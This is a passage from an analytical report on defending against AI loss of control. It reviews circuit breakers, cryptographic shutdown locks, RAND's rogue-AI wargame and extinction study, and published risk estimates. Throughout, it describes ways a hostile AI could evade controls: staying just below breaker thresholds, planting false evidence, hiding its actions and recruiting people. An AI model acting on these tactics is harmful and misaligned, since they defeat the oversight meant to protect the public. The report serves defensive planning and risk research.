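For accidental losses of control, Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers, automatic cut-offs that people install in advance and can reset quickly. Stock exchanges stop trading when prices fall too fast, and nuclear reactors shut down automatically when their instruments show dangerous readings. An AI circuit breaker might disconnect a group of trading systems that had started reacting to one another faster than people could follow. If the breaker failed, it should leave the systems disconnected.

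Circuit breakers would sometimes trip by mistake. Suppose 1,000 data centres each have one that checks for trouble every hour, and each check has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a false alarm. Each data centre would shut down needlessly about once every 11 years, but together they would have about 88 false alarms a year. That is tolerable if each false alarm stops a single building for an hour. But a single false alarm could do terrible harm if the breaker cut off a country's electricity, which is why Gruetzemacher thinks circuit breakers are mostly unsuitable for Class 2.

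Circuit breakers are also less useful against a hostile AI, which could find out what trips them and stay just below that level, or trip them deliberately to cause a blackout. But companies and governments could start installing them now without much political difficulty, since similar devices already protect markets and power grids.

### Making an impossible recovery possible

Gruetzemacher's most hopeful claim is that preparation can make some otherwise impossible recoveries possible, though extremely costly. He builds on Vermeer and Heitzenrater's idea of safeguards based on physical and mathematical limits. For example, robots could contain hardware that stops them unless a human-controlled system regularly renews a cryptographic permission. Power stations could have a manual shutdown that no software can override, and require more than one person on site to restart. An AI that had taken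 over every network would then still need human help to keep its robots and factories running.

This seems right for machines that people build, but almost every country would have to join in, since an AI could move to a country that hadn't or build its own robots without the locks. The locks also wouldn't stop an engineered disease, which would keep spreading even after every computer had been switched off. So Gruetzemacher also wants governments to monitor equipment that could make dangerous organisms or nanomachines. He admits that listing everything people would need to protect is a huge, ongoing job, and that it is unclear who could do it.

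People can also prepare for the harm that emergency measures would cause. Stockpiles of food and medicine would save lives during a long shutdown and make leaders more willing to order one. Suppose a shutdown does 10 units of harm and would certainly prevent a catastrophe that does 100. It is worth ordering if officials think the catastrophe is at least 10% likely. If preparation reduces the shutdown's harm to 2 units, a 2% chance is enough. Leaders could then act days earlier, on weaker evidence, when the AI had fewer copies.

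Gruetzemacher adds that a believable threat of shutdown might deter an AI from trying to take over. But the threat could also encourage the AI to attack before the preparations were finished. He notes that an AI that expects people to replace it soon may take big risks.

### The Robot Insurgency exercise

RAND has tested how officials might behave in such a crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes four runs of a two-hour exercise, Robot Insurgency, in which participants played senior members of the US National Security Council advising the president.

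In the first half, a cyberattack hits driverless cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States. It kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and there are reports of similar attacks around the world. Nobody knows who is responsible. The participants had to decide how to respond and how to prevent another attack. In the second half, set a week later, investigators have found that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and begun to take over factories, and nobody knows their goals.

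In the first half, participants struggled to determine who had attacked. If it was China, they wanted to prepare for a Chinese move against Taiwan. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted China's help to lock down networks before it spread. They thought the United States couldn't do both. A malicious AI could exploit this by planting evidence against a rival government, which would give it more time to spread while that government was under suspicion.

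Some measures made sense whoever was responsible. Participants mentioned strengthening the defences of vital infrastructure, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and preparing to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. But they didn't know which systems were most at risk, how to switch those off without switching off everything else, or whether the government could do so. Many of the machines belonged to private companies, and some came from abroad.

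The second half was harder. Every group wanted to counterattack but didn't know how, and their ideas ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. Participants wanted to understand the AI's motives, but it didn't communicate with them. One group realised that the AI had probably compromised the phone and data networks they would need to organise a response. Some participants thought civilians might help by destroying dangerous machines, while others feared they would destroy equipment the country needed.

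Many participants in RAND's exercise thought it might be almost impossible to respond effectively once the AI had spread around the world. RAND wrote the scenario, so the exercise isn't evidence that a real rogue AI would get that far. It also had only about 50 participants, around a third of them current or former government officials and the rest analysts. The exercise is better evidence of what decision-makers would lack. Participants asked for ways to analyse an unfamiliar AI quickly, secure communications, backup systems for food, finance and health care, and a private channel to China set up in advance. They also wanted a detailed plan, and indicated that the United States had neither thought one through nor built the means to carry it out.

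### What governments had prepared by late 2026

By then, several laws and proposals dealt with loss of control. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) lists a California law, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and a bill from US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal. The California law requires large AI developers to report serious incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. These reports would help officials learn from small incidents, but they would be too slow for a crisis like the attack on Hugging Face, which spread within hours.

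Researchers have also published advice that governments could use in a plan. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) advises governments to better protect model weights, the files that make up a trained AI. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) argues that the United States should put avoiding disaster ahead of winning the race to advanced AI. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* includes a scale of warning signs. At level 4, an AI may be hiding its behaviour strategically or causing measurable harm. At level 5, corrective measures no longer work and there are few ways left to contain the AI. A government could use this scale to decide in advance what to do at level 4, when it would still have choices.

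Governments may keep their plans secret, which makes it harder to know what they could carry out. Gruetzemacher says the public can't tell whether American emergency plans would work if vital infrastructure were lost nationwide. The White House was relying on AI companies to police themselves, according to Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout*. Members of both parties in Congress supported making developers install a kill switch in advanced AI, but experts doubted that anyone could turn off every system. Tom's Hardware also mentions a start-up that paused its tests after a kill switch failed to stop an agent.

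Ya Libnan's *AI companies plot "the day after"* (2026), a reprint of an Axios report, describes executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies privately planning for the aftermath of a catastrophe, most likely a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet, power or water. Many people in the industry expected a major event within six to twelve months. OpenAI said that it runs preparedness exercises but doesn't treat the scenarios as inevitable. Gruetzemacher thinks developers are probably the only people who could stop a hostile AI before it spread beyond a single data centre, and urges them to write their own plans for containing one. The planning that Axios describes, however, focuses mainly on educating members of Congress before they write new laws in response to a disaster.

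## How likely is an AI catastrophe thought to be, and how much does defence change the estimates?

Nobody knows how likely an AI catastrophe is, and published estimates run from far below 1% to near certainty. In the latest AI Impacts survey, the median AI researcher gave a 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power. Few people who give such estimates say what defences they expect the world to have. The effect of defence is easier to see in arguments that split the risk into steps, because better defence changes the probability of some steps but not others.

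### What AI researchers say

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the group's 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published in leading AI journals and conferences. One version of the main question asked how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%.

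Another version asked about the same outcomes, but only those caused by people's inability to control advanced AI, and its median was 10%. That should have been the lower number, since losing control is only one way AI could lead to these outcomes. Different people answered the two versions, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the result suggests that many respondents don't have a precise figure in mind. AI Impacts' *FAQ* concludes more modestly that the median was at least 5% for every wording of the question.

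AI Impacts ran its next survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the median answer to the general question doubled to 10%, while the mean rose only to 18.3%. Across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more, and 26% put it at 25% or more.

Only about 10% of the people invited replied, and worried researchers may have been more likely to do so. If they were twice as likely to reply as everyone else, the share of all invited researchers who would put the risk at 10% or more falls from 51% to about 34%. The survey probably also included too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less in the venues where AI Impacts finds people to invite. Respondents also answered a year and a half before the attack on Hugging Face.

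The same researchers were split on what pace of AI development would make them most optimistic, with 34% choosing a faster one, 34% a slower one and 29% the current one. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November that more than half of the researchers in a different survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. The events of 2026 may have changed people's minds, or the two surveys may have reached different people.

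A researcher can also give extinction a 10% chance without thinking about it much. Portfolio mentions a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern.

### What forecasters say

The Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in 2022 to compare specialists with "superforecasters", people who have been unusually accurate at predicting events a year or so ahead. After the participants had spent months exchanging arguments, the median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median AI specialist gave 3%. For a catastrophe in which AI kills at least a tenth of humanity, the figures were about 2% and 12%.

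The superforecasters' record gives only limited reason to trust them more, because it is mostly on short-term questions about politics and economics. In 2025 the institute checked the tournament's early predictions about AI. The superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. Both groups had underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. But the participants who did best on the early questions didn't hold noticeably different views about long-term risk, so the check couldn't show whose estimates of extinction were better.

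The institute also brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who weren't to spend eight weeks working through their disagreement. The two groups finished almost as far apart as they had started, with median estimates of 20% and 0.12% for an existential catastrophe by 2100. They were much closer, at 40% and 30%, on a wider set of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years. Much of the disagreement was therefore about how soon AI could become so dangerous. This matters for defence because people who expect centuries of slow progress also expect time to prepare.

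Experts disagree about AI's abilities as well as its dangers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a 2025 survey in which experts estimated the chance that by 2040 AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous unsolved questions in mathematics. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 81% and another quarter at only 30%.

In late spring 2026, the institute asked experts, forecasters and the public about an AI disaster that kills at least a tenth of the world's population. A Greek version of a Bloomberg article on Insider.gr calls the institute's surveys the best attempt at forecasting AI that its writers know of. The writers themselves think AI will "probably not" kill everyone, but that the odds are still worryingly high.

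### The most and least worried

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods, it will kill everyone. According to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, Yudkowsky refuses to soften this claim by giving a percentage. The claim is conditional, so someone who fully accepted it could still give a low overall estimate if they thought nobody would build such a system.

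Several people inside the AI industry give high figures too. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* adds that this was his personal view, not Anthropic's, and that he considers the risk from today's models low. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel prize for work on neural networks, told the BBC that 10% within a decade was "not an unreasonable estimate", but he also said that nobody knows how to estimate the risk.

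SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes interviews with current and former staff of the big AI companies. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at about 50%, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more. Palisade Research, the nonprofit that filmed the interviews, says the interviewees aren't representative, because it found them through its own contacts and people with something to say were more likely to agree to an interview.

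At the low end, LeCun has said that AI is less likely to wipe out humanity than an asteroid is. Other critics object mainly to the attention the estimates get. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports the complaint that speculation about extinction distracts people from discrimination, privacy and labour rights. This complaint could be a good reason to spend time on other problems even if the chance of extinction were 10%, but it isn't evidence that the chance is lower.

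Bengio and colleagues' *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives no probability of its own. It describes an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act early may commit themselves to measures that don't work, while those that wait for proof may leave people unprotected.

### Why the numbers differ so much

| Who gave the estimate | When | Outcome | Deadline | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
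| Superforecasters (median) | 2022 | Extinction | 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI specialists in the same tournament (median) | 2022 | Extinction | 2100 | 3% |
| AI researchers (median) | 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | None | 5% |
| AI researchers (median) | December 2024 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | None | 10% |
| Evan Hubinger | September 2026 | Extinction | About 2036 | Over 10% |

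Of the similar figures in the last two rows, Hubinger's is far more alarming because it covers a worse outcome and a much shorter time. If the risk stayed at 10% a decade until 2100, the total risk by then would be about 54%. He doesn't say it would stay the same, and it might fall sharply if people learned to control superintelligence.

Estimates also depend heavily on the outcome in question. A world in which an AI rules over eight billion living people counts as a disaster in the AI Impacts survey but not in the superforecasters' extinction figure. The word "catastrophe" is used even less consistently. Grey and Segerie use it for events that threaten about a tenth of the world's population, or 800 million people. In a study led from MIT and the University of Queensland, the threshold is more than a million deaths or a financial loss of over $100 billion, which a single hurricane can cause.

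Small changes in wording can also affect forecasts more than years of events do. In the latest AI Impacts survey, researchers thought there was a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When the question was whether every occupation would be automatable, which sounds nearly the same, their 50% date was 2098, 56 years later.

Reports of the same survey can also differ because some give the mean and others the median. If nine people say 1% and one says 90%, the median is 1% and the mean is almost 10%. In the AI Impacts results, a few very worried people account for much of the difference between the median of 10% and the mean of 18.3%.

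Estimates can depend more on who is asked than on anything else. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard event, which used almost the same question as AI Impacts. The mean answer before the event began was 50.5%. People who attend an event about extinction are presumably more worried than most, though opinion may also have shifted in the more than two years since the 2023 survey. AI safety researchers may also be more worried than most, since people who think AI could kill everyone have more reason to enter the field. But they also know the subject better than most people, so it would be a mistake to discount their views entirely.

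None of these groups has a track record on this question. Weather forecasters can check whether it rained on 10% of the days for which they predicted a 10% chance of rain. Nobody can check forecasts of human extinction this way, because it has never happened and nobody would survive to compare the forecasts with the outcome. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in 2024 that such probabilities are too unreliable to guide policy, because there are no comparable past cases and no tested theory from which to calculate them. They have a good case against treating 10% as a measurement. But a government that ignores the estimates still has to decide how much to spend on defence, and spending nothing amounts to assuming that the risk is tiny.

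### RAND's study of extinction

*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon, 2025) examines whether an AI could kill every human being if it tried, but gives no probabilities. The RAND team started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, too numerous and too spread out. They then tried to disprove it with scenarios involving nuclear weapons, disease and climate change. A collapse of civilisation that left survivors didn't count as extinction. Vermeer explains the findings in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*.

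They concluded that an AI probably couldn't kill everyone with nuclear weapons alone, even if it could launch all of the more than 12,000 warheads held by nine countries. People live in too many places for the explosions to reach them all. Burning cities would put less ash into the air than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs did. There are also too few warheads to poison all of the world's roughly 48 million square kilometres of farmland. Each would have to contaminate 4,000 square kilometres, an area two and a half times the size of Greater London.

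Disease was a more plausible threat. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave over 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually repopulate the world. But the team thought a combination of pathogens could probably be designed to kill nearly everyone infected, and an AI could spread them quickly around the world. If each of four diseases spared one person in a hundred, and surviving one didn't help with the others, only about 80 people would survive all four.

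That calculation assumes that everyone catches every disease. Some communities would isolate themselves as soon as they understood what was happening, and an AI would have to infect or kill them separately. The team saw this as the main obstacle for the AI. It is also where early detection, respirators and clean air would help most.

Ordinary global warming wouldn't cause extinction either, because people could move towards the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. The team calculated that a few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the world's annual production of plastic, would make the whole Earth uninhabitable. An AI would need to control enough chemical plants to make the gases and keep governments from noticing or stopping the work.

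Hiding such a release would be difficult. In 2018 scientists measuring the air reported that somebody was releasing about 13,000 extra tonnes a year of CFC-11, a banned gas once common in refrigerators and foam. Other researchers traced much of it to eastern China, and emissions then fell. The AI in RAND's scenario would have to release more than 20,000 times that amount. But the CFC-11 emissions had been rising for several years before anyone reported them. Detection also helps only if people can still shut the factories down.

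The study found that an AI would need four things to succeed in any scenario:

- the goal of causing extinction
- control of the physical systems that create the threat, such as missile launchers or chemical plants
- the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide its actions for long enough
- the ability to keep going without people, since killing the last survivors would take further action after society had collapsed

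If the AI lacked any of the four, the attempt would fail. Defenders can work on the last three even if they can do nothing about the AI's goals. The team thought it plausible that someone could build an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally, so it couldn't rule out extinction. *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (The Sociable, 2025) reports that the team considers AI unlikely to wipe out humanity on its own at present.

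Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* objects that an AI in control of the world would have billions of years to kill everyone. It could order some people to kill others, or have them build weapons under a false pretext. This is a strong objection to taking much comfort from the nuclear scenario, where survivors are safe only if nobody hunts them down. The objection doesn't show that an AI could take control, but it does show why RAND's result is weak evidence about existential risk as a whole, which includes permanent rule by an AI that doesn't aim to kill anyone.

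Vermeer doesn't think the risk justifies stopping AI development, because people would lose too many benefits. He recommends reducing the number of nuclear weapons, restricting the most potent greenhouse gases, monitoring more closely for pandemics and researching AI safety. Each of these would be useful even if no AI ever attacked people.

### Where defence enters the calculation

Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) shows more clearly than the surveys how defence affects an estimate. He divides the risk up to 2070 into six steps and gives each a probability, given that the earlier ones have happened. Multiplying these probabilities gives the chance that all six happen.

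| Step | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| People can build, at a reasonable cost, AI agents that plan and have powerful abilities | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
| Safe agents are much harder to build than ones that seek power in unintended ways but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some agents seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
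| This grows until nearly all of humanity is disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| The result is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Defence mainly affects the fifth step. By then prevention has failed and AI systems are doing enormous damage, but people may still contain them. If better defences halved the probability of that step to 20%, the total would also halve, to about 2.6%. The total would be zero if defences made disempowerment impossible, and about 13% if they were useless and disempowerment was certain. Anyone who accepts Carlsmith's other numbers therefore has to put the risk between those two figures.

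Soares reviewed an earlier draft of the report and gave much higher probabilities. He put the first step at 85%, the third and fifth at 95% each, and the rest at about 100%, for a total of 77%. Halving the fifth step would cut his total by 38 percentage points, compared with under three in Carlsmith's version. Defence that halved this step would therefore lower the estimate much more, in absolute terms, for someone who shares Soares's pessimism about the other steps. But his 95% for the fifth step also reflects his belief that people would have very little chance of containing such systems, so he would presumably doubt that anyone could halve it.

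The other reviewers' totals ranged from well under 0.001% up to Soares's figure. In May 2022, Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10%. To reach 10% by changing only the fifth step, he would have had to raise that step's probability from 40% to about 78%.

Multiplying the probabilities of a long list of steps can make a risk look too small. Each probability below 100% reduces the total, and people find it hard to estimate a step as if all the earlier ones had happened. If AI systems had just done $1 trillion of damage, for example, that would be evidence that they were capable and that existing defences were weak, so the chance of the next step should be higher than it looks today. The list may also leave out other routes to the same disaster. Carlsmith's list covers AI systems that seek power against their makers' wishes, but not a terrorist who orders an AI to start a plague.

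Defence can also affect more than one step. If strong defences also deterred some attacks, reducing the probability of the fourth step from 65% to 50%, Carlsmith's total would fall from 2.6% to about 2%.

### Repeated attacks

Byrnes's warning that even a good defence fails against a long run of attackers applies equally to one attacker that keeps trying. If a defence stops 90% of attempts, and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is

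1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 65%.

| Share of attempts the defence stops | Chance that at least one of ten succeeds |
|---|---|
| 90% | 65% |
| 95% | 40% |
| 99% | 10% |
| 99.9% | 1% |

The defence in the second row is twice as good as in the first, meaning that half as many attempts get through, but the overall risk falls by much less than half. The fifth step in Carlsmith's chain covers everything that happens up to 2070, so halving its probability might require a defence that is much more than twice as good against each attack.

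Real attempts aren't independent. If all ten rely on the same trick, a defence that stops one probably stops the others, and the overall risk is closer to 10% than to 65%. An attacker may also learn from each failure, which would raise the risk.

If a defence stops nine in ten attempts, an attacker that tries ten times has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. That chance falls to about 18% if each failed attempt has a 50% chance of leading people to find the attacker and shut it down for good. Catching an attacker after a failed attempt can therefore reduce the risk as much as a considerably stronger barrier would. Catching the attacker doesn't help if the first success kills everyone, or if each attempt comes from a different attacker.

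### Which estimates state their assumptions?

The AI Impacts question doesn't specify what defences respondents should assume. Two researchers could both answer 10% even if one expects governments to spend heavily on protection and the other expects them to do nothing. The superforecasters' figures also combine a view about how dangerous AI will be with a view about how well people will respond, and nobody can separate the two afterwards. Hubinger said researchers have no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence, which concerns prevention, but he didn't say how he thought defences would fare once prevention had failed.

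The Harvard survey asked its question on the assumption that AI advances would be "unimpeded". This presumably rules out a ban or a pause, but leaves unclear whether people should imagine better vaccines or more secure computers. This wording may also be one reason the answers were so high.

The MIT and Queensland study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), is clearer. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 kinds of risk over three rounds. They considered two scenarios, according to MIT FutureTech. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments continue what they already do but add no further measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks. For each risk, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm to show how probable they thought each level was. The project's summary, *[New Paper]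 Prioritizing Risks from AI*, reports that under business as usual the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years.

The study sets a low threshold for a catastrophe, so its figures can't be compared with estimates of extinction. Its mitigations include both rules for AI developers and defences such as secure networks, so it can't isolate what defence contributes. A survey could do that by asking the same people to estimate the chance of extinction twice, first with today's defences and then in a world where, say, every essential worker has a good respirator and the power grid runs on verified software.
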